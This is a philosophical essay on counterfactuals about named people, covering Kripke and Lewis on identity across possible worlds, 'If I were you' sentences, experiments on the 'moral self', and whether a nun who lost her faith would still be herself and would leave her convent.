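A name can refer to the same person even when we suppose that the person lacked everything that made them notable. Moses might have stayed at the Egyptian court and never gone into religion, and he would still have been Moses. A property is essential to someone if that person could not have existed without it, and Kripke argues that even the most important properties need not be essential. He admitted to a "gut feeling" that being evil is part of what it is to be Hitler, but he thought the feeling was an illusion, since Hitler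 might have spent his life quietly in Linz. Similarly, Maria's thirty years of devotion may be the most important thing about her, but she could still have existed without them.

Kripke did think some properties are essential, and his main example was origin. In a later lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, he asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of US President Harry Truman and his wife. We can imagine *discovering* that she was, but given that she was not, he thinks she could not have been. The Trumans might have had a daughter just like her, who even became queen of England, but that daughter would have been a different woman.

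Kripke supports the principle with an argument about tables, which we can adapt to people. Suppose Maria's neighbours could have had a daughter, Nora, while Maria's parents still had Maria. Nora and Maria would then be two people. Kripke holds that if two things are distinct, they could not have been the same thing. So even if Maria's parents had stayed childless and only Nora had been born, Nora would not have been Maria. The argument works only if the neighbours' daughter would be Nora in both situations, and someone who doubts that origin matters so much could deny that.

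Kripke did not claim to list everything essential to a person. He thought that being human might be essential too, but none of his examples is a belief. On his view, Maria would still be Maria without her faith, but she could not have had different biological parents. "If Maria's parents had been atheists" and "If an atheist couple had adopted Maria at birth" both describe things that could have happened to her. "If Maria had been the biological child of the atheist couple next door" does not, because that child would have been somebody else.

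This answers the friend who says that Maria "wouldn't be Maria" without her faith, if the friend means it literally and has no argument that the belief is essential to being Maria. But we learn very little from it about what Maria would do. We can stipulate that the woman in our story is Maria, but not that she would leave the convent, since that is what we wanted to find out.

### Stand-ins

Lewis could not accept Kripke's answer because of his view of possible worlds. He believed that other worlds are as real as ours and entirely cut off from it in space and time (Bricker 2014, *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a cow called Clover to show why this makes transworld identity awkward. Clover has four legs but might have had three. If she were part of both our world and a world where she has three legs, we would have to ask whether she has four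 legs or seven.

Lewis therefore held, in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968), that each individual exists in only one world but has counterparts in others. Maria's counterpart in another world is someone who resembles her closely in important respects, and more closely than anything else there does. "Maria might have been a teacher" is true if some counterpart of Maria is a teacher. Resemblance has many aspects, and we have to decide how much weight to give each.

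Because the counterpart relation depends on resemblance, it works differently from identity. Lewis imagined a world containing twins who resemble you equally well, so that you have two counterparts there. In another world, one person may be a blend of you and your brother, and so a counterpart of both. A counterpart of your counterpart may also be too unlike you to be your counterpart. If we changed Maria a little at a time, first her order, then her vocation, then her country, we could reach a woman who closely resembled the previous one but hardly resembled Maria.

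Kocurek's *Counteridenticals* explains how Lewis applied counterpart theory to counterfactuals. On his account, "If Maria did not believe in God, she would be living in the convent" is true if, in all the closest worlds where a counterpart of Maria does not believe in God, that counterpart lives in the convent.

Suppose there is a single closest world, and two women in it might be Maria's counterpart. Ruth has the same parents as Maria, grew up without religion and teaches in a school. Helen comes from another family but has spent thirty years in the convent, where she does Maria's work and has Maria's friends. She stopped believing last year but has stayed. The claim is false if we give most weight to origin, because Ruth is then the counterpart, and true if we give most weight to way of life, because Helen is. If the two resemble Maria equally, both are counterparts, and the claim is false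 because Ruth lives elsewhere.

On Lewis's theory, people can agree about which world is closest and still disagree about who in it represents Maria. A social worker interested in upbringing might mean Ruth, while the prioress might mean Helen. The claim is underspecified until someone says which resemblances count. Even then it may be indeterminate, because "mostly her way of life" is not an exact weighting, and a woman may be a borderline case.

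Kripke would say that Helen could not be Maria, because she has different parents. But he did not think that identity was always sharp. We would call a table the same table if a few of its chips had been different, but not if too many had been. Kripke allowed that some notion of a counterpart might be useful for such cases, without Lewis's other worlds or his reliance on resemblance. For Lewis, though, vagueness can affect any claim about what a named person might have done, however ordinary.

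### What Humphrey cares about

Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 election to Nixon. On Lewis's theory, "Humphrey might have won" is true because somebody like Humphrey wins in another world. Kripke objected that Humphrey "could not care less" whether someone else would have won, no matter how much that person resembled him. Maria could make the same objection. She may be moved when her brother tells her that she would have been happy as a teacher, but if he explains that this means a similar woman in another universe is a happy teacher, she may reasonably ask what that has to do with her.

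*Beyond the Humphrey Objection* (Sider 2006) separates several complaints within the Humphrey objection. One is that, on Lewis's account, only Humphrey's counterpart might have won, not Humphrey himself. The standard reply is that Humphrey himself might have won, because having this property is just having a counterpart who wins.

Another complaint is that Humphrey cares that he might have won but does not care that he has a winning counterpart, so these cannot be the same fact. Sider answers that people can care about something under one description and not under another. For example, a man may care that his soup is salty without caring that it contains sodium chloride. A correct analysis of what we mean need not be obvious to us.

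The reply shows that Kripke's objection does not refute Lewis's theory, but it gives us no reason to accept the theory. Sider thinks that reason has to come from what the theory can explain, such as why our judgments about what is possible for someone shift with the context. He also thinks we can keep counterparts without believing in other universes, for example by treating a merely possible person as something like a story made of sentences.

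### "If I were you"

A friend of the petrol drinker smells the glass and says, "If I were you, I would put that down." This is good advice, but it is hard to see how it could be informative if Kripke is right about identity. If the friend and the drinker could have been the same man, each would be identical to that man and so to the other, but they are two people. The antecedent is therefore impossible, and for Stalnaker and Lewis any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. The advice is then true, but so is "If I were you, I would drink it."

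Kocurek considers several ways to avoid this result. One is to treat "If I were you" as loose talk that conveys something more sensible, just as "If you lose, you lose" is trivial but can convey "Stop worrying." But "I doubt that if you lose, you lose" sounds odd, whereas "I doubt that if I were you, I would bet on that horse" sounds fine.

"If I were you" often means the same as "If I were in your position", but not always. "If I were you, I would not be in your position" makes sense, but substituting the second phrase for the first gives "If I were in your position, I would not be in your position", which does not.

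Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory, so that a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent can be false. Kocurek objects that this does not explain the pattern of our judgments. For example, "If I were you, you would be me" sounds false. If we are really supposing that two people are identical, it is hard to see why the identity would hold in only one direction.

Kocurek instead develops a brief suggestion of Lewis's, that we imagine someone in *your* predicament with *my* ideas. Each occurrence of a name or pronoun gets a tag that says which kind of resemblance matters for it. With > for "if ... would", we can write the friend's advice as

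(I₁ = you₂) > I₁ put down the glass,

where tag 1 stands for resemblance in beliefs and tag 2 for resemblance in predicament. The advice is true if, in the closest worlds where someone has the friend's beliefs and is in the drinker's predicament, that person puts down the glass. He does, because he believes it holds petrol. If we had carried over the drinker's belief about the glass as well, he would drink.

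The tags also explain why "If I were you, I would vote for me" and "If I were you, I would vote for myself" give opposite advice. With "myself", the voter and the person voted for have the same tag, so they are the same person. With "me", the voter has the speaker's preferences, while "me" picks out someone who resembles the speaker as a candidate.

Kocurek also has to change Lewis's rule. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus. To evaluate the sentence "If Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would be the second planet from the sun", we need a world where Venus has two counterparts, one for each name. Under Lewis's rule, we consider every way of matching names to counterparts, so whatever the rule makes true of Hesperus it also makes true of Phosphorus, and both would be the second planet. Kocurek solves this by evaluating the sentence relative to both a world and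 a choice of who or what represents each name there.

Suppose that Maria had been one of identical twins, and that only one of the twins believed in God. We could know everything that happened in that world and still not know whether Maria was the believer. Her origin does not settle the question, because both twins come from the same egg. Kripke can say that we stipulate which twin we mean. On Kocurek's theory, that one world contains two possibilities, one in which Maria is the believer and one in which she is the other twin. These may be equally close, as in the case of Bizet and Verdi.

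A drawback of the theory is that it makes some facts about identity contingent. Kocurek accepts that "Aristotle might not have been Aristotle" can be literally true when the two occurrences of the name have different tags, although Aristotle could not have failed to be identical to himself. By the same reasoning, "Without her faith, Maria wouldn't be Maria" could be literally true, meaning that the woman with Maria's origin would lack Maria's character. Kripke would treat the remark as a loose way of saying that she would be a different kind of person.

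### The blue dress

Kauf's *Counteridenticals and dream reports* gives an example of how speakers combine two people. Two friends are shopping for a dress. One likes the blue dress but cannot afford it. The other has the money but prefers the red one. Neither would buy the blue dress, yet the first friend can truly say, "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress." She is describing a composed individual with her taste and her friend's money.

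On Kauf's analysis, "were you" turns "you" into a set of properties that matter in the context, here having enough money, and gives them to an imagined version of the speaker. It does not state an identity. "If you were me" would instead give the speaker's properties to the friend, so it means something different. The number of properties also varies. "If Paula were Angela Merkel, she'd be the chancellor of Germany", an example from when Merkel was chancellor, is true whether we give Paula only Merkel's job or nearly everything about her.

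Kocurek argues against analyses on which "were you" simply attributes properties, because we should then be able to say "If I were rich, clever, and you", and we cannot. This disagreement is about grammar and doesn't affect the example of the two friends, since on both accounts the buyer has one woman's taste and the other's money.

### Arresting oneself

Someone might reply that "If I were you" is a strange expression and should not influence how we understand ordinary counterfactuals. Deigan, in *Counterfactual Double Lives*, answers with the sentence "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me." The antecedent is clearly possible, since the speaker could have joined the police. But the speaker appears twice in the imagined scene, as the officer and as the offender. Deigan argues that this is incompatible with the usual view of "I" and "me":

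1. If "I" and "me" are rigid, they both pick out the actual speaker in every situation we imagine.
2. The speaker cannot be two people.
3. So the sentence should describe an officer arresting himself.
4. But it describes one person arresting another.

Deigan concludes that we should give up rigidity and use something like counterparts. A defender of Kripke could say that the sentence is a disguised "If I were you", in which the speaker imagines being the officer who caught him. That reading is less natural for another of Deigan's examples, in which a criminal says, "If I were a detective, I would have solved this crime ages ago," because she need not have any particular detective in mind.

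If Deigan is right, an ordinary antecedent can produce the same mixing as "If I were you". Maria could say, "If I didn't believe in God, I would feel sorry for me." She would be imagining an unbeliever with some of her own traits, looking at a nun who has the rest. But the argument concerns how we interpret such sentences. It does not show that Maria herself could not have existed without her faith, and Deigan says that it does not refute the idea of transworld identity.

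We have to make similar choices when we ask whether Maria would leave. We suppose that she lacks her belief, but her name alone doesn't determine which of her other traits to keep. The prioress may assume that Maria would still be loyal and conclude that she would stay. Maria's brother may assume that she would share his attitudes, because he is the unbeliever he knows best, and conclude that she would leave. He may then be answering the question of what *he* would do if he were Maria, rather than what she would do. The petrol drinker's friend can safely substitute his own attitudes because they both want to avoid being poisoned, but Maria's brother cannot assume that she would share his view of what an unbeliever owes to a promise.

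### One life and two

We might try to settle who the imagined woman is with a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that a woman is the same person as a girl in the past if her consciousness extends back to what the girl thought and did, as it does when she remembers it. Parfit appeals to overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, and argues that these connections matter more than identity.

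But these theories connect earlier and later stages of a single life in a single world. Suppose Maria took the ten o'clock bus this morning but might have taken the one at nine. If she had, she would not remember the ten o'clock journey, just as she does not now remember one at nine. If being the same person required each Maria to remember the other's morning, Maria could not have caught the earlier bus.

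*Naming and Necessity* draws the same distinction in a footnote. Whether a wooden table could turn into ice depends on what changes it can survive, while whether it could have been made of ice from the start depends on what is essential to it. Likewise, Maria might survive losing her faith tomorrow, but it would not follow that she could have grown up without it.

Leibniz's Law, the principle that identical things share all their properties, may seem to rule out a Maria who believes in one world and doubts in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would equally rule out change. Bertrand Russell was unmarried at the age of one and had married three times when he won the Nobel Prize, yet he was one man. We can say that he was unmarried *in 1873* and married *in 1950*, and likewise that in the actual world Maria believes and in the imagined one she does not.

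Theories of identity over time are more directly useful when the imagined life branches off from the actual one. Kripke observed that when we ask what might have happened to something, we ordinarily suppose that history went as it did up to a certain time and then went differently. Bricker similarly describes Lewis's counterparts as people just like you until shortly before the time in question, when their lives diverge from yours.

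Suppose again that Maria finishes a book on the evening of the third of March and stops believing. On the morning of the third, the woman in the story has exactly Maria's past. For Kripke she is Maria, and for Lewis she is as good a counterpart as anyone could be. We can also ask whether the woman who wakes up on the fourth is the same person as the woman who opened the book. Both belong to the same imagined life, so Locke's theory applies. She remembers her vows, her brother's letters and the last thirty years, so by Locke's standard she is the same person. Parfit would add that most of the connections between her earlier and later character may remain.

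The earlier the imagined life branches off from the actual one, the less the imagined woman has in common with the actual Maria. If Maria had lost her faith at nineteen, the unbeliever of nearly sixty would share only her first nineteen years. Parfit's chains would still connect her to the girl of nineteen, so we can count her as Maria without supposing that she is much like the nun. She would have had forty years to develop other loyalties, so the nun's present character would be poor evidence of what she wanted.

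Kripke also notes that an alternative history can diverge from the actual one before the person exists. For example, he might have been deformed if the egg he came from had been damaged. If Maria's life had gone differently from that early on, the two lives would have no shared memories for Locke's or Parfit's account to use. We would have to identify her by her origin, or by whichever resemblances we had chosen to count.

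## Whether losing a central belief leaves the same person

A woman can have the same parents, name and childhood as Maria, the nun, and still be so unlike her that we learn little about Maria from the other woman's choices. Many people who refuse to say whether Maria would leave seem to have this worry. The argument below is a reconstruction of it, and no single philosopher has made all of it.

1. "If Maria did not believe in God, she would leave the convent" answers our question only if the woman we imagine has Maria's character.
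2. A central belief supports much of a person's character.
3. So any coherent way of removing the belief alters much of that character.
4. Past some point, there is no fact about whether the altered character is still hers.
5. So the counterfactual has no determinate truth-value.

If the argument works, it explains why the question about Maria is harder than the one about the petrol drinker, whose character hardly depends on his belief about the glass.

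### Questions that do not depend on her character

The prioress may only want to know whether she would need a new bookkeeper. If Maria lost her faith and left, the convent would have nobody to keep its accounts, no matter how much Maria had changed before leaving. To answer this kind of question, we only need the woman we imagine to be numerically identical to Maria, and on Kripke's view we can stipulate that she is.

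Sometimes we ask what a person would do in different circumstances because we expect those circumstances to change their character. A mother who knows her son is honest tells him, "If you took heroin, you would steal from us." She is warning him that he would not stay honest. It would be absurd for him to reply that he can learn nothing from the warning because the thief would not have his character. Maria's friend might similarly fear that Maria would become bitter without her faith.

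The opening premise is more plausible when we use the counterfactual to find out about the actual Maria. Suppose her brother suspects that she stays only out of duty to God and would otherwise hate the place. He imagines her without her faith to see what else keeps her there. If losing her faith would also destroy her love of quiet and her affection for the other sisters, then her leaving would not show that she lacks them now. He therefore needs those traits to stay the same, but not her whole character. Whether she would still be punctual, for example, makes no difference to his question.

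The argument therefore covers only some uses of the counterfactual. Even for those, the premise should require only that the imagined woman keep the traits the question is about.

### What her character rests on

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which people cannot bring themselves to do something although nothing outside them prevents it. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly declared, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther knew how to recant and had the strength to do it, but he could not bring himself to. An addict who cannot refuse a drug may wish that he could, but Luther did not want to be able to recant.

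Heiphetz (2018) describes a similar case from the musical *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean is living as Monsieur Madeleine, a blameless factory owner, when an innocent man is about to suffer in his place. Valjean asks himself who he is, and realises he is not the kind of person who could let this happen.

In a later essay, Frankfurt wrote that necessities of this kind make up a person's essential nature. He discussed Agamemnon, the Greek king who loved both his daughter and the army he commanded, and had to sacrifice one for the other. Frankfurt thought that after such a betrayal, the person Agamemnon had been in a sense no longer exists.

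Maria may be unable to bring herself to break her vows. If what stops her is the thought that she made them to God, then without her belief she could will to break them, which she cannot do now. On Frankfurt's view, this would change her nature.

Bernard Williams argued in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976) that we want most things on the assumption that we will be alive. Someone who wants a good dinner tonight does not usually go on living for its sake. Williams called a project a "ground project" if it gives a person's life much of its meaning, and so gives them a reason to go on living. He added that a network of projects usually plays this role, and that a life would lose its meaning only if the person lost most of them. Maria prays, teaches the novices, keeps the accounts and looks after the older sisters. If she lost her faith, she could no longer pray sincerely, but she could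 still care about the sisters for their own sake.

Frankfurt and Williams were writing about what people care about rather than what they believe, so their work supports the second premise only where the caring depends on the belief. Nor is a belief central just because it is connected to many others. Maria's belief that today is Tuesday has many such connections, but none of her character depends on it.

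### Whether the rest has to change too

A character trait can depend on a belief while it forms and later persist without it. The American psychologist Gordon Allport described such cases in 1937 and called them the "functional autonomy" of motives. A man may go to sea only to earn a living, come to love it, and still long for it after he has become rich on land. Maria's loyalty to the other sisters grew out of a shared vocation, but after thirty years of meals and illnesses together it may no longer depend on her faith. The argument is that removing a central belief would alter much of her character because the belief supports much of it. This follows only if the belief still supports those traits and nothing else would support them in its place.

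Some philosophers, known as holists, would answer that the traits must change anyway, because beliefs and desires get their content from one another. Donald Davidson argued that we can identify a belief only by its place in a pattern of other beliefs. For example, to wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person must believe that a gun is a weapon and that it is a fairly lasting physical object. He thought there was no fixed list of these further beliefs, but that there had to be a great many.

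Stephen Stich gave a well-known example in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Mrs T was a young woman when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, and the news shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she would answer that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, and she no longer knew what death was. Stich thought she clearly no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated, although she had never changed her mind about it.

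Suppose Maria, a nun, loses her faith but still says, "My vow binds me." She used to understand a vow as a promise to God. She may now mean only that she gave her word in front of people who relied on it, which is a different belief expressed in the same words. If her ideas of service, sin and forgiveness changed in the same way, much of what looked unchanged in her would have changed.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the main objection to strong forms of holism in *Holism* (1992). If every belief helps to fix the content of every other, nobody can change just one belief. On this view, when the drinker learned that his glass held petrol, he would also acquire new beliefs about Paris. Maria could not even change her mind about God, because she would have to reject the very thing she used to accept, and she could no longer think it. The argument from holism would also prove too much,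 since it would make the simple counterfactual about the drinker as doubtful as the one about Maria.

A moderate holist says that only some connections affect what a belief is about. It is hard to say which ones, but Maria is very unlike Mrs T. If she lost her faith, she would still know what people mean by "God" and what the other sisters are doing when they pray. She and her atheist brother disagree about whether God exists, and they could not disagree unless they had roughly the same thing in mind. If she came to agree with him, she would be denying what she used to affirm. A few of her ideas, such as her idea of a vow, might change in content, but most would not.

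The third premise also covers only *coherent* ways of removing the belief, and real changes of mind are often incoherent. In several of the experiments on political attitudes, people changed one belief and left related ones alone. Maria might stop believing in God but still feel that He watches her when she is unkind. She would then keep more of her character than her new beliefs could justify.

### Experiments on who seems the same

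Psychologists have studied which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. Their experiments measure people's judgments about identity, which could be wrong.

In one of the five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read a story about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. Some read that he thought and acted as before. Others read that he had lost the ability to recognise objects, all his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as the neutral point. The average rating was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Even the loss of all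 moral feeling therefore led to only mild disagreement on average.

In another of the experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years and rated how far various changes altered his "true self". The averages were as follows:

| Kind of trait | A pill removes it | It has changed in an old friend |
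|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Two of the items concerned religion. A pill that removed religious piety scored 52.1, the lowest of the twelve moral traits and about the same as a pill that removed cherished memories of time with one's parents. An old friend who had become spiritual scored 64.0, higher than one who had become honest or generous. But participants had to imagine that each pill changed nothing else in the mind. If the argument about Maria is right, this is impossible in her case.

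Feldman and Wong (2025) successfully replicated the study in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* and added comparisons between morality, ideology and religion. The entry *The essential moral self* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no failed replications.

Studies of real patients give similar results. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a 2015 study in which Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives of people with dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that mainly destroys control of the muscles. According to *Putting your money where your self is*, changes in the patients' morality strongly affected how much their identity seemed to have changed. This is better evidence than stories about pills because the relatives were judging people they had known for years. But it applies less directly to Maria, who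 would have changed her mind about something without brain damage.

Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016), in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, tested an idea closer to the second premise. They suspected that a trait matters to identity because of its causal links to other traits, whatever kind of trait it is. They gave 239 people a list of 16 features, such as honesty, shyness, childhood memories and height. Participants marked which features caused which others and rated how much a change in each would disrupt a person's identity. Some answered about themselves, some about someone close to them and some about people in general.

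Features with more links got higher ratings. The average correlation within each person's answers was 0.34 for the self, 0.38 for the close person and 0.30 for people in general, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Part of this correlation came from including trivial features such as height. Among the twelve features the psychologists had picked as important, the averages fell to 0.15, 0.17 and 0.10. When 189 other people listed important features of their own choosing, the averages were 0.24 for the self and 0.21 for the close person. When 60 people rated themselves in a repeat of the original task, posted online, the average was 0.26.

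Chen and colleagues also varied the causal links directly in stories they gave to 56 people. In one version, Jack's memories of a lonely childhood made him shy, awkward and fond of solitary activities. In another, his shyness caused the memories, the awkwardness and the fondness for solitary activities. Participants chose which of two men was more likely to be Jack, one who lacked the cause or one who lacked one of its effects. They chose the man who still had the cause 70 per cent of the time. In other stories, three causes shared a single effect, and participants chose the man who still had the effect 61 per cent of the time. So the number of links a feature has seems to matter more than whether it is a cause or an effect. Maria's faith has many causes and many effects, so we should expect people to think that losing it would change her a great deal.

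The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that research of this kind confuses identity with similarity. If Jim loses his conscience, he may seem like a different person, but he does not need a new passport and he still owes his debts. The confusion is easy in English because "the same" can have either meaning. Lithuanian uses *tas pats* for the very same individual and *toks pats* for someone just alike. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports that when researchers separated the two meanings for Lithuanian speakers, participants were more willing to say that a man who had lost his memories was the same person. This fits what Schwenkler and colleagues found when they asked people to count the men in the story of Phineas.

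Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection by asking about duties. They reasoned that people who think a loved one has only become less similar to their former self should feel the same obligations as before. Their 290 American participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. The share who said that neither patient was the person they loved was 18 per cent when the swap had no further effect, 32 per cent when both patients also lost their memories, and 40 per cent when both instead lost their moral consciences. Participants then learned that only one patient could live, and more of them refused to save either when both had lost their consciences.

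This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the story, the patients without a conscience show no feeling when the scientist threatens to torture the people they used to love. A participant could believe that such a patient is still her husband but think that she owes him less.

Urminsky and Bartels suggest that people have a third notion in mind, "personal continuity", distinct from both the all-or-nothing relation of being one individual and a count of how many features two people share. This would explain why participants use the middle of the scale so readily.

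The answers also depend on who is judging. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated an earlier study of the "true self" with a large online sample. According to Peer Community In's summary, both liberal and conservative participants thought a change reflected someone's true self more when it agreed with their own moral and political views. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity. If Maria lost her faith, her atheist brother might say that she was finally herself and the prioress might say that the real Maria had gone, even if they agreed about every detail of her behaviour.

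### Converts and borderline cases

Converts often say they have become new people. The apostle Paul told the Christians at Corinth that anyone "in Christ" was a new creature, yet in the same correspondence he called himself the least of the apostles because he had persecuted the church. He could hardly have blamed himself for this unless he thought he was still the person who had done it.

People who leave a religion still refer to their earlier, believing selves as "I". The British writer Karen Armstrong entered a convent at seventeen, left seven years later and eventually lost her faith. She has written about both the young nun and the later unbeliever in the first person. Friends and families usually also treat someone who has left a religion as the same person. They may complain that the person has changed, but they still send birthday cards and expect the person to remember old quarrels.

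These cases are good evidence that people remain numerically the same. That is consistent with the fourth premise, which is about character, but many apostates seem to keep much of their character too. A loss of faith may even come from the person's character. If Maria left because she could not bear to say prayers she no longer believed, she would be showing the same hatred of pretence that she has now. Molouki and Bartels (2017) report that people tend to see their own improvement as self-discovery, but that imagining an unspecified change in their core traits makes them feel less connected to their future selves. This may explain why someone who once saw apostasy as a kind of death can later see it as growing up.

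The fourth premise is still true as a general claim. If we change a character one small trait at a time, at some stages "it is still her character" will be neither clearly true nor clearly false. But "bald" is vague in the same way, and a man with a full head of hair is still clearly not bald. Similarly, the drinker who learns about the petrol clearly keeps his character, while a Maria who loses her faith and becomes a cheerful swindler clearly does not keep hers. The argument needs a further premise, that removing Maria's belief would leave her somewhere between these clear cases.

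Even with that premise, the conclusion does not follow, because the opening premise is about when a counterfactual is useful and the conclusion is about whether it is true. Suppose the woman in the closest world has lost her faith and leaves the convent, and her character is a borderline case of Maria's. The counterfactual is true, because it requires only that Maria leave, and she does. But it is indeterminate whether the counterfactual answers her brother's question, because he wanted to know about a woman with Maria's character.

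A defender of the argument could reply that her brother's question contains an unstated condition and means "If Maria did not believe in God *and were otherwise herself*, would she leave?" "Otherwise herself" is vague, so it may be unclear which worlds the question covers. On Stalnaker's method for Bizet and Verdi, the claim that she would leave is then indeterminate only if she would leave on some reasonable ways of making those words precise and stay on others. The reconstruction therefore supports the narrower conclusion that Maria's counterfactual is indeterminate when someone asks the question with this condition in mind and whether she leaves depends on the borderline traits.

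### The same person but a different agent

In an online debate about what happens to someone's values when their picture of the world changes, one participant argued that a believer who loses her faith may be the same person afterwards, but that the agent she was has died and been replaced by a new one with the same name. The participant reasoned that God is part of a devout believer's whole idea of the world, not a separate item in it, so she cannot remove Him and judge what the rest is worth. The participant added that a truly committed believer cannot imagine becoming an unbeliever and would not accept that unbeliever as her successor.

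Another participant replied that a crisis of faith can be dramatic without changing what the person ultimately values. When Maria discovers that her picture of the world was wrong, she needs something to guide her as she builds a new one, and her deepest values are the obvious candidate. If she valued comforting people and had thought that prayer was the best way to do it, she might comfort them by becoming a nurse instead. The same participant suspected that believers think of losing their faith as a kind of death partly because religions encourage them to.

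The proposal improves on "she wouldn't be Maria" because it allows the woman who leaves to be Maria. It also does not assume that believers cannot imagine unbelief, which is false of the many believers who imagine it well enough to dread it. But it depends heavily on what "agent" means. If an agent is whoever makes decisions and answers for them, then the unbelieving Maria seems to be the same agent, because the convent's suppliers could still ask her to explain the bills she approved last year. If an agent is a particular set of ultimate aims and a picture of the world, then a new agent appears whenever these change enough. That is close to saying that her character has changed, and it leaves open how much change is enough.

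It is also unclear why the believer should decide whether the unbeliever she might become would still be her. At fifty-eight, Maria may disown that unbeliever, but at sixty, having lost her faith, she may say that she was the same woman all along. Parfit's young Russian socialist tried to give his earlier judgment authority over his later one, and his wife could see some force in both judgments. The later Maria has lived both with and without faith, which is a reason to listen to her, although she may understate how much she has changed.

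If the proposal is right, "Maria would leave" could be true of the person without being evidence of what the agent now living in the convent wants. This problem doesn't arise for the drinker, because the same agent who reaches for the glass would put it down.

### Caring about someone who may not be you

If losing her faith could leave it indeterminate whether Maria survived as numerically the same person, she would face the practical problem of how much to care about what happened to the woman who came after. Robert Williams (2014) studied this problem in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, using an example from Peter van Inwagen. A woman called Alpha steps into a machine, the Cabinet, which disrupts her psychology, and somebody called Omega steps out. Omega is psychologically connected to Alpha, but it is indeterminate whether the connections are strong enough for Omega to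 be Alpha.

Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, a broker offers her a deal in which she pays 100 dollars now and Omega gets 10,000 dollars later. Paying would mean giving up a party with her friends. Alpha is entirely selfish, so she cares about Omega only so far as Omega is herself. Robert Williams assigns a value of −100 to her life before the Cabinet, +100 to the extra years, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party. The last column of the table shows the totals if Alpha and Omega are psychologically connected to degree 0.7, with whatever happens to Omega given seven-tenths of its value.

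| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha | Connected to degree 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the deal | +100 | −100 | +40 |
| Refuse it | +10 | −90 | −20 |

She should accept if Omega is Alpha, and refuse and enjoy the party if not. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, so she cannot use these two columns to decide. The last column follows Parfit, who thought that we should care about psychological connections rather than identity. On his view, she should accept.

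David Lewis wanted to agree with Parfit about how much to care and still say that identity is what matters. He thought of a person as a series of stages with strong enough psychological connections between them, and held that there is no exact fact about how strong is enough. Alpha and Omega are one person on some acceptable ways of drawing the line and two on others. If 70 per cent of the acceptable ways make them one person, we can say it is determinate to degree 0.7 that Omega is Alpha.

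Robert Williams points out that this does not yet settle what Alpha should do. Philosophers who agree about the degree can still disagree about what she should believe. On one view, she should wholly reject the claim that Omega is her, because it is not determinately true, and refuse the deal. On another, she should accept the claim, because it is not determinately false, and take the deal. On a third, it is itself indeterminate how confident she should be. On the remaining view, her confidence in the claim should equal the degree to which it is determinate.

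He argues that only this last view lets Lewis have both things he wanted. Let *c* be Alpha's confidence that Omega is her. If identity is what matters, the value of accepting the deal is

100*c* − 100(1 − *c*) = 200*c* − 100.

If psychological connection also matters in the way Parfit thought, the value must be +40. The two are equal only when *c* = 0.7, and refusing the deal gives the same result. So Alpha should be 70 per cent confident that Omega is her, even though she has nothing more to find out.

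One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting either starting assumption. Parfit would drop the claim that identity matters. Someone who thinks survival is all or nothing would deny that she should care less about a future self just because the connections are weaker.

Suppose Maria has inherited some money and is wondering whether to keep a little back in case she loses her faith. If it would be determinate only to degree 0.7 that the unbeliever was her, she should, out of self-interest, give the unbeliever's comfort seven-tenths of the weight she gives her own. She may also care about the unbeliever for unselfish reasons, as she would about any old woman with no savings.

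Robert Williams writes about survival, not character, but we can treat borderline cases of character the same way. Maria's brother might be 70 per cent confident that the woman he imagines leaving still has enough of Maria's character to tell him something about his sister. He would have to choose that figure himself. He could not take it from the ratings in the psychologists' experiments, because they measure how changed a person seems to other people, and he and the prioress would probably give very different ratings.

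## What a person would want if better informed

The simplest way to work out what someone would want if they knew better is to keep their desires the same, correct their beliefs, and see what they would then choose. For the last step, the standard method in decision theory is to represent desires by utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants each possible outcome, and beliefs by probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. A rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

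### Keeping the desires and replacing the beliefs

Suppose the petrol drinker gives a utility of 10 to drinking gin, −1,000 to drinking petrol and 0 to putting the glass down. He thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the glass holds petrol. The expected utility of drinking is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99.

This is more than 0, so he drinks. If we keep his utilities but make him 99 per cent sure that the glass holds petrol, the sum becomes

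0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −989.9,

and he puts the glass down. The numbers are invented, but the answer would survive large changes to them. He would put the glass down at any probability of petrol above about 1 per cent. If he minded petrol only a tenth as much, he would still put it down at anything above about 9 per cent.

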